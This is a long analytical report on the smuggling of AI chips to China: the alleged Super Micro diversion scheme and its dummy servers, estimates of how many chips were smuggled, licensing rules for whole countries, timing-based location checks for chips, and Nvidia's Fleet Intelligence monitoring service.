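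Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, a figure that news reports often mistake for the amount smuggled. The only specific figure for what reached China is at least $510 million worth, between late April and mid-May 2025. The indictment also says that most of the servers Company-1 ordered went to China, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of how many chips smugglers have moved, assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth reached China. It estimates that the full $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips.

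### What Sun admitted and what Liaw denies

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea establishes that he conspired with others to send servers to China illegally, but it doesn't establish every detail in the indictment or prove anything against Liaw.

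Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The main point still in dispute is therefore whether Sun had help from inside the company. Sun's plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask (EconoTimes, 2026, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*).

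### How Company-1 met each check

Company-1 had to convince Super Micro that it would use the servers itself. Prosecutors say Company-1's executives and the defendants prepared false records to show this. As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The staff had good reason to ask where Company-1 could install so many machines. Chang allegedly helped produce false leases for data-centre space, and he and Liaw allegedly worked to get the holds lifted.

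If the indictment is right, the compliance staff saw that something was wrong, but two senior colleagues were working against them. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) said the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme, which seems a little unfair to the staff.

In August 2025 the compliance team audited Company-1's stock and recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say the inspectors were looking at non-working replicas of Super Micro's machines, and that the real servers had already gone to China. Chang allegedly controlled the auditors' access and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. According to The Next Web's account of the indictment, *The dummy server and the chip war*, another auditor who should have been on site was away enjoying himself at the front company's expense.

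The Commerce Department did its own end-use check in December 2025. The day before, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers from boxes and put them on others. They prepared some of the dummies from the August audit in the same way and packed them in Super Micro's boxes. EconoTimes reports that Sun then allegedly answered the officer's questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. The Justice Department describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection, so the officer may not have believed it. Even so, prosecutors did not announce charges until three months later, long after the servers were gone.

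### Why counting boxes fails

A matching serial number on a label doesn't prove that the server is in the box, because anyone who has received the real server can move or copy its label onto a replica. An auditor who checks the replica's label against the seller's shipping list will still find a match. The dummies only had to look right from the outside, since nobody expects to switch on a machine that is still in its packaging.

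The packaging should have raised questions. AI servers lose value as better chips appear, so a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them usually wants them running quickly. Construction delays can be a legitimate reason to keep servers in storage, but then the buyer should be able to show an unfinished data centre and a contract for its electricity. The false leases provided an explanation on paper, but visiting the leased building would have been a much better test.

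Advance notice also gave Sun time to change the stickers. Random visits would force a smuggler to keep every site ready all year, which is more expensive and means more people know about the scheme. But random visits alone would not have been enough, because Company-1 still had dummies from August when the officials came in December and could have left them permanently labelled. A corrupt employee of the seller can also warn the buyer about an audit. American officials need permission to enter a private warehouse in Thailand, and asking for it gives some warning.

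Reading serial numbers from running machines would have made a larger difference. A working server stores its serial number electronically, and Nvidia's management software can read separate numbers from the chips inside. An inspector could ask to see particular machines switched on and compare these numbers with the seller's records, a check that an empty replica would fail immediately.

The inspector should choose the machines at random from the seller's list, because a sample taken from the machines on display would never include a missing one. A small sample is enough to expose large-scale smuggling. If a fraction *p* of the listed servers is missing and the inspector asks to see *n* of them, the chance of finding none missing is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a tenth of 2,107 servers had gone to China, asking to see 30 would reveal at least one missing server with a probability of about 96 percent.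 If half had gone, asking to see five would give a probability of about 97 percent.

Smugglers could adapt to this too by driving a few genuine servers from one site to the next, unless inspectors read the numbers at every site at the same time. They could also alter a cheaper machine's software to report a false number. Preventing that requires attestation, in which the chip signs its response with a secret key.

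The hardest tactic to counter is installing the real servers, letting the inspector test them, and shipping them afterwards. Epoch AI quotes a report about a $120 million order arranged by a broker who called himself William. The order was so large that Nvidia required a visit to check that the equipment was properly installed, yet Epoch counts its 2,400 chips among those smuggled. An inspection shows where a server is on one day, and visiting often enough to close the gap between inspections soon becomes expensive.

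Simple counts can still help if the smuggler has not put anything in place of the missing equipment. Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. That shortfall gives investigators an obvious place to start, although the other 50,000 chips might have been in transit or in storage, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them was diverted.

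### Other prosecutions

Many smuggling cases involve deliveries to an intermediary under a false description. Dummy servers seem to be much rarer, perhaps because few smugglers buy enough to attract repeated audits.

Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that in early October 2026 federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company, accusing him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China. An intermediary inside the United States has an advantage over Company-1 because a domestic purchase needs no export licence and officials have no foreign warehouse to visit.

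In August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung charged nine people, alleging that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 590 chips. If the other 56 servers stayed in place, a visitor would have seen a real, working installation. Only a comparison with the full list of 130 would have shown that more than half were missing.

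Houston prosecutors allege that workers at a US warehouse tried to deceive customs officers by replacing Nvidia's markings with labels for SANDKYAN, a brand that does not exist. Two defendants were in custody when the US Department of Justice (2025) updated its announcement of the case in December 2025. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites Chinese sellers who labelled shipments as tea or toys.

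Customs officers sometimes detect such false labels. Since 2025, Malaysia has required permits to ship AI chips of American origin out of the country. In June 2026, its officers seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). They were worth about US$13 million (the headline uses Singapore dollars). In October, Malaysia stopped a shipment of servers worth US$12.2 million that had been declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Together, the two seizures were worth about 5 percent of the servers that allegedly reached China from Company-1 in a few weeks of 2025.

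Sellers can also stop an order before it ships. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes an order for 232 servers, worth about $61.8 million, supposedly for a company in Thailand. In January 2024 the seller, apparently Super Micro, noticed that the Thai company was not included on emails about the order, but someone who worked for a company in China was. Employees of the chipmaker, probably Nvidia, were also suspicious. The seller put the order on hold and refunded the partial payment.

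The same kind of check therefore stopped a $62 million order but failed to stop orders worth $2.5 billion. The Thai buyer took no visible part in the purchase, whereas Company-1 could show executives, warehouses and leases. It also allegedly had allies among the seller's senior staff. A manufacturer can reduce the risk from such allies by giving its compliance staff the final decision on holds, so that people who earn money from a sale cannot release a held order.

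Convictions are not certain even when investigators find the goods. EconoTimes compares five American prosecutions involving 14 defendants. These have produced guilty pleas and judgments, but a judge excluded key evidence in one case.

### How many chips reach China

Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) reports that chip companies have repeatedly denied that smuggling happens and that the White House has played it down. After the Super Micro indictment, Nvidia called diversion a "losing proposition" because it does not service or support smuggled systems, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. The lack of support evidently did not deter customers who, by Epoch's account, sometimes paid one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

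Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from the cases they know about or look for traces in trade and procurement records.

CNAS modelled two smuggling routes for 2024. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk from server makers and re-export part of what they receive. CNAS gave each uncertain quantity, such as the number of fronts, a range of plausible values and ran the model many times with values drawn from those ranges. The median estimate was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with results ranging from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a rough comparison, CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s if the sellers were telling the truth.

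Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how much AI computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. It added up alleged diversions, then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated reports and increased it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. Separately, it multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The diversion method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power), and the resale method gave about 700,000. Epoch's combined median estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

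The agreement between Epoch's two methods offers limited reassurance, because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence and the resale method borrows from the CNAS model. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions, so the diversion estimate depends heavily on two cases that no court has fully tested. The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling, a range based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

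The estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 is consistent with Epoch's count of 466,000 physical chips. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk projected the CNAS estimate forward and got a lower figure of 378,000 physical chips, or 452,000 H100-equivalents.

Trade statistics provide evidence of smuggling that does not depend on indictments. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap. Smugglers have a reason to deceive Malaysian customs but much less reason to deceive Chinese customs, because selling these chips is not illegal in China.

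But countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. One country may record where goods were made and the other where they were last loaded, and a country may not count goods that only pass through its ports as exports. Some of the servers may also have contained unrestricted chips. If all of the missing $3.2 billion was for servers like Company-1's, at the same average price, it would represent about 100,000 chips, or roughly a fifth of Epoch's count, which is plausible for a single transit country.

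Kondi, of the research group C4ADS, looked for individual transactions instead. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, through companies without the usual credentials and as part of much larger contracts. Fifty shipments, worth about $13.4 million, went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. A third route runs through companies with hidden owners, mainly Megaspeed. The totals for these purchases and shipments are far smaller than the other estimates because Kondi counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, so they are better evidence of the routes chips take than of the number of chips involved.

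| Source | Period | Method | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Model based on known cases | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Zakaria (ChinaTalk) | 2024–25 | CNAS model projected forward | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | Alleged diversions combined with resale market | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
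| Juniewicz | 2024–25 | Gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records | About $3 billion of chips | – |
| Kondi | 2023–Jan 2026 | Purchases and shipments found in records | $15.1 million of chips | Lower limit |

Even smuggling at the low end of Epoch's range would be a serious failure of the controls. At the high end, China would have obtained more of its AI computing power by smuggling than from legal imports and domestic production combined. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* also concludes that evasion is probably more common than people suspect. It identifies 11 possible tactics across four stages, from buying the chips to shipping them through a third country, and argues that analysts have underestimated the number of ways to combine them.

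### Licences for whole countries

A government that cannot tell honest buyers from fronts can require a licence for all of them, as the November 2026 rule does for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. BIS said these countries presented an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to ChinaTechNews' *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a milder, "higher-than-normal" risk. Both assessments cover whole countries, where most buyers may be honest.

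Politics may have affected the rule's timing. According to the Reuters article *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026), the rule came after reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling, when Lutnick was under pressure to strengthen export controls. Trump was also leaving for a meeting with Xi Jinping. The department imposed the rule without first asking for public comment.

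Previously, a seller could ship servers to Thailand unless it knew or had reason to suspect that they would go elsewhere. Under the new licensing rule, it must wait for BIS to approve the sale, even if it has no such suspicion. In another American case, in Los Angeles, prosecutors say that the shipping papers named Malaysia or Singapore, destinations that did not require a licence at the time, and appeared valid when the goods left. Those shipments would now need a licence or an exemption.

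If Company-1 was in Thailand, the rule would also have covered its purchases. An official who did not work for Liaw or Chang would have seen the orders grow and could have refused them or asked to visit the data centre first. But the application would have relied on the same evidence that Super Micro received: a statement that Company-1 was the end user and leases showing that it had room for the servers. An official who approved the application from these documents alone would have been no harder to fool than the auditors.

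Smugglers can also move to other countries. Kondi's trade records show three transit countries, Malaysia, Vietnam and India, and only Malaysia is on the list. The list also does not cover intermediaries inside the United States, like those in the Houston case. An American front company might qualify for the rule's exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States.

The burden on lawful buyers is large and began before BIS announced the rule. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cites banking executives who said that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stalled as the industry waited for possible American controls. Some of those data centres may have been meant for Chinese customers, but half of the country's projects are unlikely to have been fronts for smugglers.

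BIS could make licences more precise by attaching conditions to them. In 2025, CNAS proposed that foreign buyers be required to prove periodically, using software on the chips, that their chips were not in China. An honest Malaysian data centre could then get its servers if it regularly provided evidence that they were still there, while a buyer like Company-1 could not meet the condition just by showing a warehouse full of labelled boxes.

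## Timing a chip's reply to bound its distance

A data centre can provide evidence of where its chips are by letting them answer timed messages from landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations. A dummy server cannot answer these messages. Feldgoise told Tavenner that he and his colleagues at CSET judged ways of locating chips by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They found that only physical inspections and this method, called ping-based location verification, met all four criteria.

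### How a check works

Modern AI chips already support attestation, and a location check adds a clock:

1. The landmark server generates a new random number, called a challenge, sends it to the chip and starts timing.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops timing when the reply arrives, then checks that the signature belongs to this chip and this challenge.
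4. The server repeats the exchange and keeps the shortest time.
5. It converts that time into a maximum distance and compares the result with the distance to the nearest restricted territory.

The challenge has to be a new random number each time, or a smuggler could record the chip's answers in Singapore, move the chip to China, and play the answers back from Singapore. Because the number is random, the chip also can't answer before the challenge arrives.

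Timing the chip's reply relies only on the server's clock. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also describes a version in which the chip sends the current time, which would require trusting a clock in the owner's possession.

A later implementation plan with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests about 20 exchanges. Congestion and detours delay some trips, but no trip can take less time than the distance allows, so the shortest time is the most informative.

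### From time to distance

Let *d* be the distance to the chip in kilometres, *v* the fastest speed at which a signal could travel in kilometres per millisecond, and *p* the least time the chip needs to sign the challenge. The challenge takes at least *d*/*v* milliseconds to reach the chip, and the reply takes at least as long to return. The round-trip time *T* is therefore at least 2*d*/*v* + *p*, which rearranges to:

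*d* ≤ *v*(*T* − *p*)/2

The formula for the maximum distance holds without correction even if the reply takes a different route from the challenge, since neither route can be shorter than *d*. Methods that estimate a chip's actual distance often assume that both directions take equally long, and the implementation plan cites work by Abdou and colleagues on correcting for differences between them.

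Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, which is a realistic speed for internet traffic. In a vacuum it travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which no technology can exceed.

The safest choice for *p* is zero, which can only make the bound too loose. Each millisecond of signing time that is not subtracted adds 100 kilometres to the bound at fibre speed, or 150 at light speed. Subtracting too much is more dangerous, because a chip that signs faster than expected would seem closer than it is. The right value is therefore the chip's shortest possible signing time, not its average.

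If a landmark in Singapore receives a reply in 2 milliseconds and *p* is zero, the chip is within 200 kilometres at fibre speed, or 300 at light speed. A chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, or 17 at light speed. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply within about 13 milliseconds means the chip is outside every Chinese province. A data centre in Singapore could therefore pass even with a fairly poor connection.

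The 2-millisecond reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore, because the circle also includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. That would matter if an export licence specified a particular building. The reply also doesn't show who is logged in to the chip.

Whether a chip passes the check can depend on whether the calculation uses fibre speed or light speed. IAPS gives an example, based on real internet delays, in which a landmark in Osaka checks two chips. At fibre speed, a chip in Tokyo that replies in about 9.3 milliseconds must be within 933 kilometres, which rules out China. A chip in Shanghai takes about 48.5 milliseconds, so it could be up to 4,848 kilometres away and a regulator would have to investigate. At light speed, the limit for the Tokyo chip grows to about 1,400 kilometres, just enough to include Shanghai, so the chip's honest owner fails the check.

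Based on some experiments with real delays, IAPS expects the light-speed version to often fail chips that are where their owners say they are, perhaps more than half the time. The fibre version is more practical, but it leaves a small opening for smugglers who can send signals by radio or laser. IAPS thinks exploiting it would take a lot of effort and might not work, because switching from fibre to another medium and back also takes time. A landmark in Tokyo would avoid most of the problem.

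### Borders and landmark placement

A nearby landmark doesn't always show which country a chip is in. Suppose a data centre is in Lang Son, a Vietnamese city about 15 kilometres from China, and the nearest landmark is in Hanoi, about 130 kilometres away. The closest part of China is about 135 kilometres from Hanoi. If the bound assumes that signals travel at fibre speed, the reply must arrive within 1.35 milliseconds to rule out China, and the round trip would take 1.3 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable. A more plausible reply time of 2 milliseconds gives a bound of 200 kilometres, which includes part of the Chinese region of Guangxi. If the bound assumes light speed instead, the limit falls to 0.9 milliseconds, which no chip in Lang Son could meet over fibre.

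Moving the landmark to Lang Son would barely change this. A landmark's distance from the border is at most its distance from the chip plus the chip's distance from the border. If the chip is *s* kilometres from the border, the check can therefore tolerate at most 2*s*/*v* milliseconds of detours, router delays and unsubtracted signing time. For Lang Son that is 0.15 milliseconds at fibre speed. With a landmark beside the data centre, the check could tolerate nine times as much delay in Hanoi and more than 100 times as much in Singapore.

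IAPS gives the Polish city of Gdansk as another difficult case, because it is about 100 kilometres from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. The same formula allows about 1 millisecond of extra delay there, a limit that is demanding but possible to meet with good connections.

The implementation plan recommends placing more landmarks near the borders of restricted countries, and singles out Taiwan and South Korea. This helps where the main problem is a distant landmark. For a site like Lang Son, a regulator would need other evidence, such as an inspection, or would have to accept that the site cannot pass.

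IAPS thinks several landmarks each would probably be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are far from the main restricted countries. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, one landmark could cover a large city or a subregion. IAPS expects a global total of several dozen at most. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* gives a figure of fewer than 500, but that is for good accuracy everywhere, which is harder than ruling out a few countries.

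Any detour in a message's route increases the calculated distance, so the landmark's connection matters as much as its position. IAPS found that a message's round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. At fibre speed, a reply that slow could come from anywhere on Earth. The implementation plan therefore prefers landmarks in data centres with direct links to the chip owners' internet providers. It warns that in some countries even domestic traffic travels through foreign networks.

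### Why relays and added delay do not help

Now suppose a smuggler moves the Singapore chip to Shanghai and leaves a relay at its old internet address. The relay receives the challenge almost at once but doesn't have the key to sign it, so it has to forward the challenge about 3,800 kilometres to Shanghai and wait for the answer. That round trip takes at least 38 milliseconds by fibre.

Residential proxies and transfer stations can give at least some answers themselves, but a relay can't without the chip's key. If it passed the challenge to a lawful chip nearby, that chip would sign with its own key and the server would reject the answer.

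The smuggler can also slow the replies down. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the bound at fibre speed, so the circle grows until it includes permitted countries as well as China. This works if the regulator only checks that the reply is consistent with the chip's registered location, but not if the regulator requires proof that the chip is outside a prohibited country. For example, if a Russian company runs a chip in Kaliningrad that it has registered in Gdansk, a slow reply is consistent with both cities, so it passes the first test and fails the second. IAPS recommends the second test, with a fixed time limit for each landmark. A chip that misses the limit may still be in a permitted place, but its location remains unproven.

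Older methods are easier to mislead because they estimate a machine's location. They convert each delay into an estimated distance and look for the point that best fits the distances from several landmarks. An attacker who delays the replies to some landmarks more than others can move that point. In one experiment that IAPS cites, such an attack shifted the apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection.

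Attackers can also make ordinary pings seem faster. Pings carry no signature, so someone else can answer them, or answer them early. Researchers have combined both tricks to place a machine's apparent location within a few tens of kilometres of a chosen target.

The implementation plan keeps some of this weakness. It uses the delays measured between its landmarks to fit a curve showing how far a message usually travels in a given time. This gives smaller circles than the physical limit does, so fewer compliant chips would fail. But about 5 percent of the messages traveled farther than the curve allows, so a smuggler with an unusually fast connection could beat the check.

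Such connections can be leased, and IAPS estimates that a strand of dark fibre (unused cable) between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost about $7,800 to $117,000 a month. A private line avoids congestion and detours, which could make a chip look closer than the curve predicts, but it still can't carry a signal faster than 200 kilometres per millisecond. A regulator could use the curve to decide which chips to look at first, and clear a chip near a border only if it meets the stricter limit.

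### Satellites and network maps

Satellite positioning is far more precise than timing. IAPS puts the error of GPS at about 3 to 100 metres in most cases. But the receiver works out its own position and reports it, so the regulator has to trust both the report and the radio signals behind it. One research team spent about $200 to build a device that imitates GPS signals. Real signals also often fail to reach chips deep inside a data centre. An outdoor antenna could pick them up, but it would give the antenna's position, and the chip could be somewhere else.

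Europe's Galileo satellites sign their signals so receivers can detect forgeries. The implementation plan suggests using these signals alongside timing at sites near borders. This could help at Lang Son, although someone might still record genuine signals there and replay them to a receiver across the border.

Network maps locate a chip by its internet address or by nearby mobile masts and Wi-Fi stations. They have the same weaknesses as geofencing, and IAPS cites a demonstration that fooled such a method with less than $120 of equipment. Measuring nearby masts would also usually require adding an antenna to the chip.

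### How precise the measurements have been

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that timing checks are already used commercially and that a demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips succeeded. The chips already have the necessary communications hardware. A former Intel firmware engineer told AI Frontiers that adding the checks would not be much work for Nvidia.

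*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports the best measurements on working AI hardware. Alpay and Alpay rented chips from cloud providers and tested whether they were where the providers said. In the first test, the machine was supposed to be in Sofia. Thirty measurement stations answered, and the smallest circle the timings gave for the machine's location had a radius of 3,168 kilometres. The timings ruled out nine false locations on several continents but could not rule out Reykjavik.

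They then used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, to time connections to the rented machines. For an Nvidia B200 chip, 169 devices got a response. The nearest got its response in 0.79 milliseconds, which means the machine was within 79 kilometres of that device. The combined measurements put the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed site. For an older V100 chip, 167 devices put the machine within 270 kilometres of its claimed site. This result was less precise because the nearest reliable device was farther away and could only place the machine within 298 kilometres of itself. In both tests, the timings ruled out all 11 false locations.

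These results show how important a nearby landmark is. They are less informative about borders, since the false locations were cities scattered around the world. They are also weak evidence of security, because the devices timed ordinary connections to the host computer rather than replies signed by the chip. A dishonest provider could have put a relay at the claimed site and kept the chip elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay argue that a fingerprint of the chip, based on tiny differences in how fast its parts read memory, solves this problem. The fingerprint can expose a substitute chip, but a relay could forward the fingerprint test to the real chip and answer the timed connection itself.

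Other studies report broadly similar precision. The implementation plan cites a median error under 100 kilometres in Europe with 80 landmarks, and about the same in the United States with 450. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for a law requiring location checks, puts the precision at about 50 miles (80 kilometres). Tang and Tran expect early versions to be much less precise, to within a few hundred miles. IAPS estimates that timing methods are precise to within 10 to 1,000 kilometres.

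A median error of 100 kilometres means that half the estimates are off by more than that, and these studies did not measure how often a data centre that is where its operator says it is would miss a fixed time limit. An error of 20 kilometres could place a chip in Lang Son on the Chinese side of the border, whereas even several hundred kilometres would make no difference for a chip in Singapore.

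### What the bound assumes

The formula gives the distance to whatever signed the challenge. If someone copies the key out of the chip, any computer near the landmark can answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access may be able to copy the key.

A smuggler might not need to copy the key if the check is badly designed. AI chips usually rely on a general-purpose processor in the same server to handle network messages. The implementation plan says this processor should only pass on messages the AI chip has signed and should not be able to sign any itself. Otherwise a smuggler could leave the processor in Singapore to answer the check and send the AI chip to Shanghai. A check that verified the chip's signature once and then timed ordinary pings to the server would have the same weakness, though it would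 be faster and easier to build.

The landmarks must also report reply times accurately. Someone who takes over a landmark in Singapore can make it report a 2-millisecond reply from a chip in Shanghai. In research that IAPS cites, controlling a third of the landmarks moved an estimated location by about 700 kilometres. If one quick reply is enough to clear a chip, an attacker needs to hack only one landmark. A regulator can make this harder by requiring quick replies to two or three nearby landmarks run by different companies, though that means building more landmarks.

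An honest landmark with the wrong recorded location causes the same problem. One of the 169 devices in the B200 test was registered far away but recorded a reply in under a millisecond, which is physically impossible at that distance. Alpay and Alpay could discard it because the other 168 agreed with each other. A system with only one landmark near each city could not make this comparison.

IAPS warns that the Chinese military could tamper with landmarks inside China. No landmarks are needed there to show that a chip is outside the country, since a quick reply to a landmark in a permitted country is enough. CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip company, for example, might be reluctant to expose its own customers.

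### Chips that do not answer

A smuggler has little to gain from letting a chip in Shanghai answer timing challenges, because the slow reply would attract attention and blocking the challenges is easier. Regulators should therefore expect many smuggled chips to stop replying rather than report from the wrong place, so the system's value depends heavily on how regulators respond when a chip doesn't reply.

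Lawfully owned chips also fail to reply when they break, lose power or sit in a warehouse. Company firewalls block outside pings by default, so an owner who has never heard of the scheme would fail every check. Treating each missed reply as a violation would overwhelm investigators with false alarms, but ignoring missed replies would let smugglers escape detection by unplugging a cable.

A sensible rule would put chips that don't reply in a separate category, neither cleared nor presumed smuggled, and give the owner a deadline to explain. Under the implementation plan, owners would report when they resell or retire a chip, and results would be compared over hours or days before an alarm was raised. New chips also need a deadline for their first reply, because otherwise a buyer like Company-1 could say for months that its data centre was unfinished while the servers were already in China.

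Looking at each owner's chips together also helps. If ordinary faults silence 1 percent of chips in any week, an owner with 2,000 chips would have about 20 silent ones, and rarely more than 35 if the faults were independent. Two hundred silent chips would need an explanation. The cause may be innocent, such as a power cut that silences a whole building, but that should be easy to confirm. A smuggler could stay within the normal range by taking a few chips from each of many owners, but this would be slow and involve many more people.

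If the explanation isn't convincing, Avellar suggests following up with a video or on-site inspection. Avellar also proposes asking owners at short notice to return particular chips, which nobody yet does to enforce export controls. This would work well for chips that don't reply, because an honest owner can mail in a broken chip, while a smuggler would have to get the right one back from China in time.

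Someone also has to know which chips should reply. CSET recommends making one body responsible for tracking every chip's intended location, even after the chip changes hands. Otherwise, if a chip didn't reply, its first buyer could say it had sold it, and the regulator would have to trace each later sale.

IAPS describes a harsher response, in which a chip slows down or stops working when it can't confirm its location. A smuggler who blocked the checks would then lose computing power. But a failed landmark or a damaged undersea cable could also shut down a hospital's servers. The implementation plan would allow automatic penalties only after thorough testing. The chip would also need a clock that its owner could not alter, so that it could measure the time since it last passed a check.

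## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and proof of a chip's identity

Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that Nvidia introduced in 2025, is the closest thing to a location check already running on large numbers of AI chips. Nvidia built it to help data centres find chips that are overheating, idle or about to fail. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the operator sees the results on a dashboard.

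### What the software reports

The agent measures power use, temperature, errors and how busy each chip is. It also reads the chips' serial numbers. According to Nvidia's technical documentation (*Get detailed node information*), the service records each server's public internet address, city, country and coordinates. It keeps data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*.

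On newer chips the service also runs an attestation check, daily or whenever the operator requests one. According to Nvidia, the agent requests measurements of the chip's firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware), and the chip signs them with a key whose certificate traces back to Nvidia. A separate Nvidia service verifies the signature and compares the measurements with reference values for an unmodified chip. The record shows whether the chip passed, whether its reply matched the challenge, and whether its certificate is still valid.

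Only the two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support this attestation check. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, runs the software without attestation, according to Nvidia's *DEB Installation*. For these chips, Nvidia must rely on serial numbers read by software on the operator's own server. Those numbers can be wrong even if no one has tampered with the software. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes record a bug that reported duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips. Nvidia was looking at options for older generations, according to TechRound's summary of a Reuters report.

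Nvidia's documentation is less clear about location. TechInformed, also summarising Reuters, reported that the software would estimate a chip's location from its telemetry and the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, much as other internet geolocation services do. The specification has fields for coordinates but none for a reply time or a maximum distance, so an auditor who receives the coordinates can't recalculate them. The chip's signature doesn't authenticate the coordinates either, because it covers the firmware measurements instead. If Nvidia times the signed reply, the result limits how far the chip can be from the server. If it times ordinary traffic, a relay in a permitted country could make the chip appear to be there.

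Operators can download an inventory report, signed by Nvidia, that lists each server's location, serial numbers and attestation result. The signature shows that nobody has edited the report since Nvidia issued it. That would have been useful against Company-1, whose auditors could check only labels and boxes, but it doesn't make the coordinates more accurate. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* explains that the report still lists servers the operator has removed from the service, with their removal dates. It doesn't list servers that never joined, so an auditor would still have to compare it with the seller's records.

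### The requirement for neoclouds

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the service already monitored more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia would keep visiting customers' sites. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a narrower measure that required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

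A hundred thousand chips is relatively few, since Megaspeed alone had imported more. Nvidia did not say what share of its chips the service covers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the announcement also gave no start date, did not say which chips the tool applied to, and named no penalty for operators that refuse. The announcement described the tool as a way for customers to verify their products for BIS audits, but did not say whether BIS would receive data at other times.

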